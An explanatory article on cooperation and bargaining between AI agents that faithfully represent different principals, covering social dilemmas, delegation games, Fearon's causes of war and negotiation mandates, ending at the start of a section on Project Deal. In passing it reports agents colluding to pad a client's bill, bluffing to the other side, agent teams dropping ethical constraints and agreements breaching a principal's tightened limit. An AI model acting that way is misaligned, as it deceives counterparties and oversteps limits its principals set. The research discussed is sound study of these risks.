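# Cooperation between AI agents that faithfully represent different principals

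## Agents, principals and the assumption that each agent is faithful

People, firms and governments have begun to use AI agents to deal with others on their behalf. These agents are programs that plan and act toward a goal with little supervision. When both sides use one, the two agents serve parties with different interests. Researchers study cooperation between such agents in AI safety and in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The central difficulty is that each agent can serve its own side well and still leave both sides worse off than they needed to be.

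Suppose two engineering firms can win a public contract only together. Their joint profit would be $10 million, and each firm could earn $2 million on other work if the talks failed. Each firm has its own AI agent negotiate for it. Both firms gain from any split that gives each more than $2 million, so they have $6 million of gain to share, but a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents from different companies to interact more and more often, and warn of failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

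Each firm in this case is a principal. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents with different owners, defines a principal as the party that an agent acts for and must answer to. A setting has multiple principals when at least two independent principals each have an agent and none has authority over the others' agents. Unlike two departments of one company, the two engineering firms have no common superior who can settle a dispute, so they must either agree between themselves or accept an arbiter.

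A faithful agent pursues its own principal's interests as that principal would want. Researchers also call such an agent "individually aligned". Being faithful requires more than following instructions. In a short talk, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) described two Amazon sellers of a book on fly genetics who had automated their prices. One program set its price at about 0.99 times the competitor's and the other at about 1.27 times, so each full round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter. The prices climbed to about $24 million before the process stopped. Both programs did exactly what their owners had written, but neither was faithful, because no bookseller wants a price that nobody will pay.

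*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses "cooperation" to mean finding ways to improve the parties' joint welfare, and "bargaining" to mean the methods by which agents try to negotiate such improvements. In the contract case, the firms cooperate by making the $10 million rather than the $4 million they would earn apart, and their agents bargain to settle who gets what.

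### Two faithful agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Now suppose the firms have signed. Each agent must decide whether to put its firm's best engineers on the project (cooperate) or keep them for other clients (defect), and neither can see the other's choice until the work is under way. The table gives the payoffs, with the first firm's payoff first.

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
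|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the second agent cooperates, the first firm gets 5 if its own agent defects and 3 if it cooperates. When the second agent defects, the first firm gets 1 if its own agent defects and nothing if it cooperates. Defection is better for the first firm either way, and the same is true for the second, so both agents defect and each firm gets 1.

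Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Moving from there to mutual cooperation would triple what each firm receives. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

The argument does not require either agent to be disloyal. The payoffs belong to the firms, so an agent that cooperated would be giving up its principal's money whatever the other agent did. Replacing either agent with a more loyal or cleverer one would not change the outcome.

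The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of several social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better if everyone cooperates but individually rational players may defect. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two motives for defecting. "Greed" is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, 5 − 3 = 2 in the table. "Fear" is the loss avoided by defecting against a defector, 1 − 0 = 1. Both are positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt only fear is positive, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if each player expects the other to cooperate. Only greed is positive in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and crash if both defect.

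An obvious reply is that firms deal with each other more than once. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. Steady cooperation earns 3 a round, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 a round after that. If a payoff is worth a fraction γ as much when it comes one round later, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ 1/2. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), the paper behind the talk, accepts this solution but gives reasons not to rely on it. Some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Repetition also allows a great many equilibria, good and bad, with no guide to which one the players will reach. And the cooperation can be brittle. In one model of players on a social network, a gradual change in the parameters took the group that could sustain cooperation from everyone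 to no one.

### Why aligning each agent does not align the system

Conitzer and Oesterheld use the Traveler's Dilemma to show that a slight conflict of interest, less sharp than the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is enough to cause the trouble. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, so its overall quality, q, is the lower of the two numbers. People care only about q. Each agent's payoff is q plus a small bonus, which is 4 if it chose the lower quality, 2 if both chose the same, and 0 otherwise.

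If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, because it gives up one point of quality and two points of shared bonus for the full bonus of 4. The other agent now has 6 and does best by dropping to 5, which gives it 9. The undercutting continues until both choose 0 and get 2 each, where neither can gain by changing its choice alone. This is the only equilibrium, and it is the worst possible result for the people the service is for. A longer quality scale can bring the agents' alignment with q arbitrarily close to perfect without changing the result.

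Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning the individual agents is not enough to align the system they form. They also suggest that the game can be read as one in which each agent is perfectly aligned with a different group of people, and the two groups have slightly different aims. The agents are then fully faithful, but the service still collapses.

### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) turned this observation into a general model in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. A delegation game has equal numbers of principals and agents, and only the agents act. Each combination of their actions determines payoffs for the agents and payoffs for the principals, which may differ.

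Their example has two self-driving cars, each choosing between an autobahn and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, less a congestion penalty of 3 or 2 if both cars take the same road. The passengers have tastes of their own. Sourbut and colleagues give these numbers, with the first car and its passenger listed first:

| Roads taken | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
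|---|---|---|
| Both autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First autobahn, second beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First beachfront, second autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. The first passenger would have preferred the beachfront. If each car had its own passenger's preferences, the first could take the beachfront and the second the autobahn, which gives both passengers their highest possible payoff. Faithfulness solves most of the problem in this example, but it doesn't guarantee the best outcome. If the first car takes the autobahn and the second the beachfront, the passengers get 3 each, and neither gains if only their own car switches, so two faithful cars could settle on those routes.

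The model has four measures, most of which run from 0 to 1. Individual alignment measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from 0 when they are opposite to 1 when they are identical. Both sets of preferences are first rescaled so that a difference in units does not count. Individual capability is how close an agent comes to the best reply available to it. Collective alignment compares the agents' preferences with the welfare of the group. Collective capability (CC below) is the share of the gap between uncooperative play and the best joint result that the agents close. Sourbut and colleagues proved that any one measure can take any value while the other three stay fixed. An observer therefore cannot predict how well an agent will cooperate from the fact that it is perfectly faithful.

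Their main theorem bounds the principals' loss, meaning the best average payoff the principals could have had minus the one they get:

loss ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + R

M grows with the misalignment between agents and their principals and is zero when every agent is faithful. w* is the best average payoff available to the agents, and w₀ is their average in the worst Nash equilibrium. Individual mistakes lower that average to wₑ, a loss of w₀ − wₑ. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'. R is a remainder that can appear when the agents weight the principals differently from the principals' own average.

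For two faithful and rational agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, M, the cost of mistakes and R are all zero, and r is 1, which leaves (1 − CC) × (3 − 1). Agents with no ability to cooperate can therefore lose their principals up to 2 each, which is exactly the loss from mutual defection. That is 40 per cent of the full range of payoffs, from 0 to 5. Sourbut and colleagues showed that two perfectly faithful and rational agents can lose 98 per cent of the range if each gets 0.99 from mutual cooperation and 0.01 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. They used the Traveler's Dilemma to prove that the loss can approach 100 per cent even as collective alignment approaches 1.

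They also ran simulations on small random games, varying one of the four measures at a time and holding the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games. The researchers attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate when there are only about ten outcomes, so the result is weak evidence about large negotiations.

The formalism leaves out a good deal. Each principal has exactly one agent and takes no action of its own. The agents choose once and at the same time, so there are no offers, counter-offers or threats. Collective capability measures how well the agents did but not the means they used, such as promises, norms or institutions. The loss is an average over principals only, so it excludes effects on anyone else.

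The model also takes the agent's preferences as given, but in practice a principal has to tell its agent what it wants. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) proved that describing itself honestly is a principal's best policy exactly when its agent already takes the best action the principal could have steered it to. Dube calls such an agent loyal. Suppose that the best bid in an auction is half of what the item is worth to the principal, but a prudence rule limits the agent's bid to 40 per cent of the value it is told. To get the best bid from this slightly unfaithful agent, the principal must overstate the value by a factor of 1.25.

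### Obedience, cooperation and everyone else

Discussions of AI safety often fail to distinguish three questions: whether an agent obeys its principal, whether agents reach good joint outcomes, and whether those outcomes are good for everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues call obedience a "vertical" problem, between a principal and the machine below it, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between principals whose preferences all count. In their view, alignment research has focused on the vertical problem and given less attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

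A good answer to one question does not guarantee good answers to the others. The engineering firms' agents may be faithful and still fail to agree, or they may agree quickly by colluding to pad the bill they send to the public client. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues more generally that an individual can conform perfectly to its specification and still take part in collective dynamics that cause harm.

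Some experimental evidence suggests that good conduct in single agents does not carry over to groups, even without rival principals. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents acting as a consultancy or a software company. The teams met business goals better than the single agents but followed their ethical specifications less closely. Agents working on a narrow part of a task dropped constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. But this field assumes perfect individual alignment, which no one has yet achieved. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews this experiment and similar ones, and notes that none of them establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

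### The claim that readable code makes trust possible

If faithful agents defect because neither can rely on the other, the remedy would be to give each a reason to do so. AI agents may be able to provide that reason by letting each other read the programs that produce their behaviour, which they could in principle do before dealing with each other. A human negotiator can make a promise but cannot show the process by which he will later decide whether to keep it. The claim is that this condition, called code transparency, lets agents trust each other in ways people cannot, so that they have less to gain from deception and less to fear from each other.

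The idea is older than current AI. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the simplest version, in which a program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and later by Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. It entered the AI safety literature largely through research agendas. Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2020, Clifton expected that agents able to verify parts of one another's internal workings would change which commitments are credible, but he did not assume that the change would be entirely good. AI systems lack some signals that people have evolved, such as visible anger, and a technology that makes promises credible can also make threats credible.

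In December of that year, Dafoe and colleagues set out what a solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma needs. It helps if one player commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other then prefers to cooperate too. More information about the payoffs does not help, since both players already know them. A player acting alone usually finds this commitment hard to make, because it has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. A program specifies a pattern of behaviour in writing, which is why program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium between programs that can read each other, attracted attention.

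For the claim to hold outside a theorem, the code an agent shows must be the code that decides what it does, and the reader must be able to work out from that code how the agent will act. Conitzer called the basic result "very theoretical and probably very brittle" when he presented it in 2023. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, had already found difficulties even when each side sees the other's true procedures in full. They extended the question from software to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's source code. Some designs that look cooperative defect against each other, and some that look hostile cooperate. Critch and colleagues concluded that as long as designers cannot predict the outcome of even one such game, it makes little sense to model them as being in equilibrium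 with one another.

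## Why faithful agents may still fail to agree

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents know which outcome they would like to reach together, but neither can trust the other to help bring it about. Bargaining adds a difficulty because many outcomes may be better for both sides than a fight, and the two sides rank them differently. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in the case of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fight when fighting is costly. Whatever settlement a war leads to, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. An explanation of war between rational leaders therefore has to identify what stopped them from reaching that agreement.

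### The deal that both sides prefer

In Fearon's example, two parties, A and B, must divide $100. If they cannot agree, they fight for the whole sum. Fighting costs each party $20, and each has an even chance of winning. The disagreement outcome, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives A more than $30 and less than $70 is better for both than fighting. This bargaining range is $40 wide because a fight would cost the two parties $40 in total.

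More generally, suppose that A wins with probability p and that fighting leaves A and B worse off by fractions a and b of the prize's value. Both then prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b to fighting. The result requires that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize finely enough. It would also apply outside war, for example to two firms' agents arguing over damages. Fearon notes that economists have explained costly lawsuits in much the same way.

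The range can disappear if the parties disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance, each values the fight at 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $60. Together they want at least $120 from a prize of $100, so no split satisfies both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to 140 per cent or less. At least one side must be too optimistic, since the true chances add up to 100 per cent, but a faithful agent that believes its principal can get $60 by fighting has no reason to settle for $50.

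### Private information and the motive to misstate it

To explain how two rational parties could both be so confident, Fearon adopts a principle from the economist John Harsanyi, that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, at least one must have private information, a fact relevant to the bargain that the other cannot check. Private information alone does not explain the disagreement, because both sides could gain by pooling what they know. They don't pool it because each also wants a better share, and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

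Suppose A and B agree on the even odds, but A does not know what a fight would cost B. A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that B's cost is $40 and a one-in-four chance that it is $20. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. If A offers slightly more than $30, B will accept whatever its cost, and A keeps almost $70. If A offers slightly more than $10, B accepts only if its cost is $40. A then keeps almost $90 three times in four and gets $30 from a fight the rest of the time, an average of about $75. A faithful agent for A therefore makes the lower offer and takes a one-in-four risk of a fight that both sides would rather avoid. Fearon proved that the best demand carries some risk of war under very broad conditions, as long as A's own cost of fighting is not too large.

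B cannot remove this risk by talking. If A made better offers whenever B announced a low cost of fighting, B would always announce one, and A would learn nothing. Such announcements leave the risk of war in Fearon's model unchanged, unless A picks its demands at random. A signal is informative only if a less determined party would not want to send it. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it may also cause the war.

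Some information also loses its value when a party reveals it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that the Japanese had no good way to correct Russia's view. The Russians would not have believed a general boast, and explaining the plan in detail might have ruined it.

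### Why no bargaining procedure solves the problem

Better rules of negotiation cannot always ensure that agents reach a mutually beneficial deal. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for a simple and common case, in which a seller has one object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to itself and regards the other's value as a random draw from a known range. The draws are independent, every value in each range is possible, the two ranges overlap, and neither party minds risk. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or one of the parties has to take part at an expected loss.

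The proof first replaces any bargaining procedure with one that has the same results, in which both parties report their values to a broker and neither gains by lying. To keep the seller from overstating its value, the broker must leave it some profit, and more when its value is low. The buyer needs a similar reward for not understating its value. For every worthwhile sale to go through, these rewards would have to add up to more, on average, than the sales produce.

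Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The subsidy needed for full efficiency is then one-sixth of the range, about $16.70, which equals the average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25.

A simple procedure does this well. Both parties name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus about $8.33. A seller with a value of $40 then asks for $51.67 and a buyer with a value of $60 offers $48.33, so they lose a sale that would have created $20. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales fail this way, but these are the least valuable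 ones, so the loss is about 16 per cent of the total possible gain.

Faithful agents would produce these losses because a seller's agent that asked for exactly what the object was worth to its principal would sell more often but earn less on average. Greater intelligence would not prevent them, since the theorem already assumes that both traders are fully rational.

The theorem depends on its conditions, however. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption that the value of the object and the value of money add up. They found that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. Above all, the theorem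 is about values that the other side cannot see. If both parties could verify each other's values, they could trade at any price between the two.

### Agreements that one side would break

Parties with no secrets may still fail to agree if one of them would gain by breaking the agreement. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not help here because the gunslinger who is shot cannot retaliate.

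In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side. Each must receive at least that much to prefer peace, which would take $110 when only $100 is available. An even split would still be better for both than a fight they start together, but neither could rely on the other to respect it. They lack a credible commitment, which is a restriction on one's own later choices that the other party can verify.

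A shift in power can have the same effect. A side that expects to be stronger next year cannot bind itself to modest demands then, so a rival with good odds today may prefer to fight now. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) identifies large and rapid shifts of power as the common mechanism behind several kinds of war. Suppose that fighting destroys a fifth of the value at stake and that both sides care enough about the future. In Powell's version of Fearon's model, one side then attacks if the other's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

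Fearon points out that the declining side in such a war fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack. In this model both sides know each other's motives perfectly, so the declining side has not misjudged its rival's. Two firms' agents could be in this position if one firm were about to gain a large advantage, and reading each other's goals would confirm the problem without solving it.

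Fearon's other possible cause is indivisible stakes, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. If no available settlement falls within the bargaining range, the parties may fight even though fighting leaves them worse off on average than a fair division would. He thought this less convincing than private information or the inability to commit, because parties can usually pay each other, bring in other issues or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Powell argued that indivisibility is not a separate cause. War is a lottery that destroys some of what the parties have, so both sides always do better with a lottery that has the same odds and no fighting. In the example, tossing a coin for the whole $100 is worth $50 to each party, compared with $30 from fighting. The difficulty is making the loser hand over the prize, which is a commitment problem.

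Powell also warns against treating every war as a misunderstanding. Britain was uncertain about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made a series of concessions. By 1939 it had learned enough to conclude that it could not accept what would satisfy him, and this made war more likely.

### Two fair rules and two different splits

Even if the agents know everything relevant about each other and a court will enforce whatever they sign, they must still choose one split from the range. They could use any of several fair rules to do so.

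Suppose firms A and B are negotiating how to share the gains from a project. A can get at most $100, B can get at most $50, and their shares, x for A and y for B, can total at most $100. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considers two highly rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement outcome. Here the firms' gains are x and y dollars. When x + y = 100, the product xy is largest if x = y, so each firm gets $50.

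In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different solution. Their rule gives the parties gains in proportion to the most that each could have hoped for. A could have hoped for $100 and B for $50, so A gets twice as much as B, or about $66.70 to B's $33.30.

Both rules avoid waste, treat parties in identical positions identically, and ignore the units in which each party's payoff is measured. They differ on one axiom. Nash required that removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change the outcome. If B had no $50 limit, the two firms would be in identical positions and would take $50 each. The limit only removes splits that give B more than $50, so under Nash's axiom they should still take $50 each.

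Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with the requirement that B should not end up worse off when B can get more for any given payoff to A and A's best possible payoff is unchanged. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose A and B can reach payoffs of (100, 0), (75, 75) or (0, 100), or mix these by lottery. The Nash solution is (75, 75). Adding the option (100, 70) improves B's opportunities, but the Nash solution moves to that option and B loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives each party about 76.9.

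Neither axiom is unreasonable, and each firm has a financial reason to prefer one of them. A's agent can demand $66.70 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, while B's agent demands $50 under the Nash rule. Each demand follows from a respectable theory of fairness, but they total $116.70 and only $100 is available. If both agents insist, both get nothing.

Nalebuff (2019) observes that human negotiators, too, choose the way of looking at a negotiation that favours their own side when two ways lead to different results. He describes negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own. The larger company could buy ingredients more cheaply, which would save $5 million, and the two sides had to decide how to divide the saving.

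### Experiments with agents that had different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when developers train agents on different ideas of a good outcome. In one of its games, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the larger total, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Choosing by a coin toss that both can see gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two averages.

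The researchers trained pairs of agents in repeated versions of this game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in two games where players collect coins on a grid. Some agents used LOLA, a learning method that accounts for how the other player is learning. Others used a form of tit-for-tat, in which they learned to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and punished a partner that seemed to cheat.

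The test paired agents that had not trained together. They typically still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary coin game, which have one obvious way to cooperate. In the concert game and an unequal version of the coin game, results were slightly worse when separately trained agents pursued the same measure of welfare, and much worse when they pursued different ones. In the unequal coin game, tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook an agent with a different idea of fairness for a cheater and punished it.

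Disagreement over which outcome to aim for was enough to cause these failures. The agents fully knew each other's rewards, so private information cannot explain them. In the concert game, a temptation to cheat cannot explain them either, since neither player gains by going to a different concert from the other.

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a list of acceptable welfare measures instead of a single one. If an agent noticed that its partner was following a different measure, it picked again from its list. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no measure in common. But an agent that would accept either of two measures ended up following whichever one an inflexible partner insisted on. Each principal therefore has some reason to give its agent a shorter list, and if both do so, the lists may no longer overlap.

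These were small agents trained for simple games in 2021, and the researchers wrote the lists of norms by hand. Unlike current language models, the agents could not discuss fairness in words. The results show how the problem can arise, but they are poor evidence of how often it would arise between today's agents.

### The argument that capable agents would settle

There is a natural objection to all this. If conflict is bad for the principals, and the agents are both faithful and very capable, surely they will find a way to avoid it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

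1. Conflict is costly, so there is some deal that both principals would prefer.
2. Capable agents can work out that such a deal exists and find one.
3. A faithful agent will not choose conflict when its principal would prefer an available deal.
4. Capable, faithful agents will therefore avoid costly conflict.

The premise that a better deal exists is well supported. Fearon proved it under broad conditions, and Powell extended the proof to indivisible stakes by allowing lotteries. Both add that the parties may be unable to enforce the deal, so the argument depends on enforcement as well as intelligence.

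Harsanyi's principle and a related theorem by Robert Aumann offer the best support for the premise that the agents could find a deal. Two rational agents cannot keep different estimates of who would win if their rationality and their beliefs are common knowledge. Capable agents may also be better than people at predicting the result of a fight. But they may also be better at deceiving each other, and the loss in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem remains however well they reason.

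Harsanyi's principle requires rational agents to start from the same prior, the set of probabilities an agent holds before it sees any evidence. Torges disputes this in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, arguing that there are many reasonable priors and that rationality does not determine which one an agent should hold. In machine learning, an agent's prior could depend on its random initial weights or on the opponents it met in training. One agent might then believe that its threat was credible while the other thought it was a bluff, and they might never see evidence that settled the question.

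A serious argument also supports the premise that a faithful agent will take an available deal. Powell recalls that in 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a natural bargaining game with complete information. The game has only one equilibrium in which every threat is one the players would carry out, and in it the first offer is accepted. Rationality therefore seems to select a split, but only once the rules of the game are fixed, and different rules favour different parties. In the $100 example, if both sides know all the costs, whichever side can make a single final offer keeps about $70. Agents that understood this would have a reason to argue over who makes the offer.

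The premise also leaves out the difference between a single deal and a general policy. A's principal would rather accept $31 than fight, but would not want an agent known to accept $31, because B's agent would then never offer more. Torges likewise argues that agents that accept any efficient agreement are easy to exploit, so developers are unlikely to want them. Each principal would like its agent to hold out for more at least some of the time.

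Suppose both agents name their demands at the same moment and fight if the demands total more than $100. A does best to demand $60 if B will demand $40, and $50 if B will demand $50. Every pair of demands that adds up to $100 and gives each side at least $30 is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose A expects B to demand $40, while B expects A to demand $50. Then A demands $60, B demands $50, and they fight. Each did the best thing for its principal given what it expected, and the definition of rationality does not determine which expectation was right.

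Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to make the same point. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, and they came close to it anyway. He doubts that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to avoid the danger.

The agents might first try to agree on a rule for choosing between rules. Nalebuff notes that a procedure van Damme devised in 1986 for resolving competing solutions leads to the Nash solution. In the project above, that solution would give A $16.70 less than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so A's agent has a reason to reject the procedure. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He takes seriously the possibility that sufficiently reasonable agents would work out axioms that both could accept, but he doubts whether training will produce such agents.

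Experiments with people give this doubt some support. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In a study Torges cites, average offers were usually between 42 and 48 per cent among Western university students, but ranged from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies. Ideas of a fair offer seem to depend partly on upbringing. AI agents that learn from similar data might have more compatible ideas, but the LOLA agents in the concert game settled on different outcomes even though they had all used the same method. Torges therefore suggests that developers agree on compatible bargaining features before they know which arrangement would favour them.

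The argument gives a good reason to expect capable agents to settle many disputes that people would fight over. It does not show that they would settle all of them, because a faithful agent has reason to want a deal and also to hold out for a better one.

### What readable code could change

Code transparency would help much more with some of these causes than with others. The table covers the case where each agent sees the other's real code and fully understands it.

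| Cause of failure | What code transparency could remove | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Uncertainty about facts in the agent's program, such as the lowest offer it will accept | Facts that only the principal knows, and plans that lose their value once the other side sees them |
| Inability to commit | Doubt about whether the agent will keep a promise that its program contains | The principal's power to replace the agent or break the agreement itself |
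| Indivisible stakes | Doubt about whether the losing agent will accept the result of a lottery | The losing principal's power to keep the prize |
| Different priors | Uncertainty about what the other agent believes | The difference in beliefs, if both priors are reasonable |
| Disagreement over fairness | The risk of mistaking another fairness rule for cheating | The choice between rules that favour different principals |

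## Representing someone in a negotiation: what agents need to know and how they perform

The agents in Fearon's and Nash's models know exactly what each outcome is worth to the party they represent. An AI agent that negotiates for a real person or firm has to learn this from its principal, usually through a page of instructions or a short conversation. It also has to know how much it may decide alone. Even a model that bargains well may serve its principal badly. Experiments since 2025 have had language models negotiate for principals, and some have used real goods and money.

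### The mandate

A mandate is the set of instructions and permissions under which an agent negotiates. It should cover the principal's preferences, the worst terms the principal would accept (called the reservation value, or the reservation price in a sale), the tactics and disclosures the principal permits, and when the agent must stop and ask.

The two engineering firms could earn $10 million together or $2 million each apart. The first firm might tell its agent to accept any share of $5 million or more, refuse anything below $2 million, and ask about offers in between. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) describes SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test that uses mandates of this kind. A language model negotiates for a simulated principal over refunds, medical bills, deposits or second-hand sales. In 28 per cent of situations the agent needs approval before it shares certain documents, and in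 47 per cent it must not mention a particular sensitive fact. Sometimes no acceptable deal exists, and the agent should walk away.

A mandate can also change during the talks. In 30 per cent of Liu's situations, the principal tightens its limit on the third turn. Of the agreements the tested models reached after such a change, 13 per cent met the old limit but not the new one.

When Liu's agents ask their simulated principal a question, it takes one turn and they always get an answer. But real users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval, according to *Trustworthy agents* by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Anthropic responded by adding a mode to its coding tool in which the user reviews the whole plan before the agent starts. A negotiator cannot plan in such detail, because its next move depends on the other side's. But a mandate with two thresholds has a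 similar advantage, since the principal decides the clear cases in advance and is asked only about the doubtful ones.

Anthropic appears to be still deciding how its agents should negotiate. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while allowing for a fair result (summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI帮你讨价还价？*, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment, but the newspaper's unnamed sources said it was weighing how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of an AI on the other side. They said the company had also explored a signed document in which the user confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Such a document would help settle disputes about what the user had authorised, but it would not show the other side that the agent will obey it.

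### Loyalty to one side and honesty towards the other

An agent owes loyalty to its principal, but honesty also involves the other party. Suppose the second firm's agent asks what smallest share the first firm would accept. The first firm's agent could answer in several ways.

| Answer | Is it true? | Does the $2 million minimum stay secret? |
|---|---|---|
| It gives its minimum as $2 million | Yes | No |
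| It declines to discuss its minimum and proposes $6 million | Yes | Yes |
| It explains that it must ask its principal about any share below $5 million | Yes | Yes, but the other side learns what the agent can accept alone |
| It gives its minimum as $5 million | No | Yes |

Stating the true minimum is honest but disloyal, because the second firm could then offer slightly more than $2 million and keep almost all of the $6 million gain. Stating a false minimum is a bluff. Proposing $6 million is not a lie, even though the first firm would take less, because a proposal is not a claim about the minimum.

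Liu takes five duties from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's account of what agents owe their principals. The agent must not accept terms worse than the principal's limit, must stay within its authority and must keep the principal's secrets. It must also pursue available remedies and make no false factual claims on the principal's behalf. By this standard the bluff is a breach, and the agent can protect the secret by declining to answer instead.

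A principal who cares only about this deal might want its agent to bluff, because the other side may believe it. Bluffing should gain little against an equally capable agent, just as B gained nothing by announcing a low cost of fighting in Fearon's model. It works best against a credulous agent, whose principal bears the loss. Faithfulness therefore does not rule out bluffing. That requires a separate rule of honesty, which either the developer trains into the agent or the principal writes into the mandate.

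Liu's results do not show how often current models bluff. Liu wrote a procedure for judging false claims made to the other side but left it out of the reported figures. A model could bluff in every negotiation and still get a perfect main score.

### Project Deal

The most detailed evidence from a market with real principals comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. Each employee then had an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings on the company's messaging platform, haggled in ordinary language, and closed deals without consulting anyone. Their instructions set limits but never required them to seek approval. Anthropic does not recommend this arrangement for real use.

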